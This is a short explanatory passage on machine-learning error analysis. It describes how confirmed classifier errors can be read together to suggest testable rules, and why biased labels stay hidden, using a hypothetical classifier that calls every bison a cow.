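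When reviewers confirm the recorded label, the model's error is real. Reading these errors together may suggest a rule that the developer can test on new inputs, as Vendrow and colleagues did. Biased labels are harder to find. In world D, a classifier that calls every bison a cow matches the labels, so it has no measured errors to review. A random sample of 300 successes would include about 36 bison, but only a reviewer who can tell a bison from a cow would notice them.
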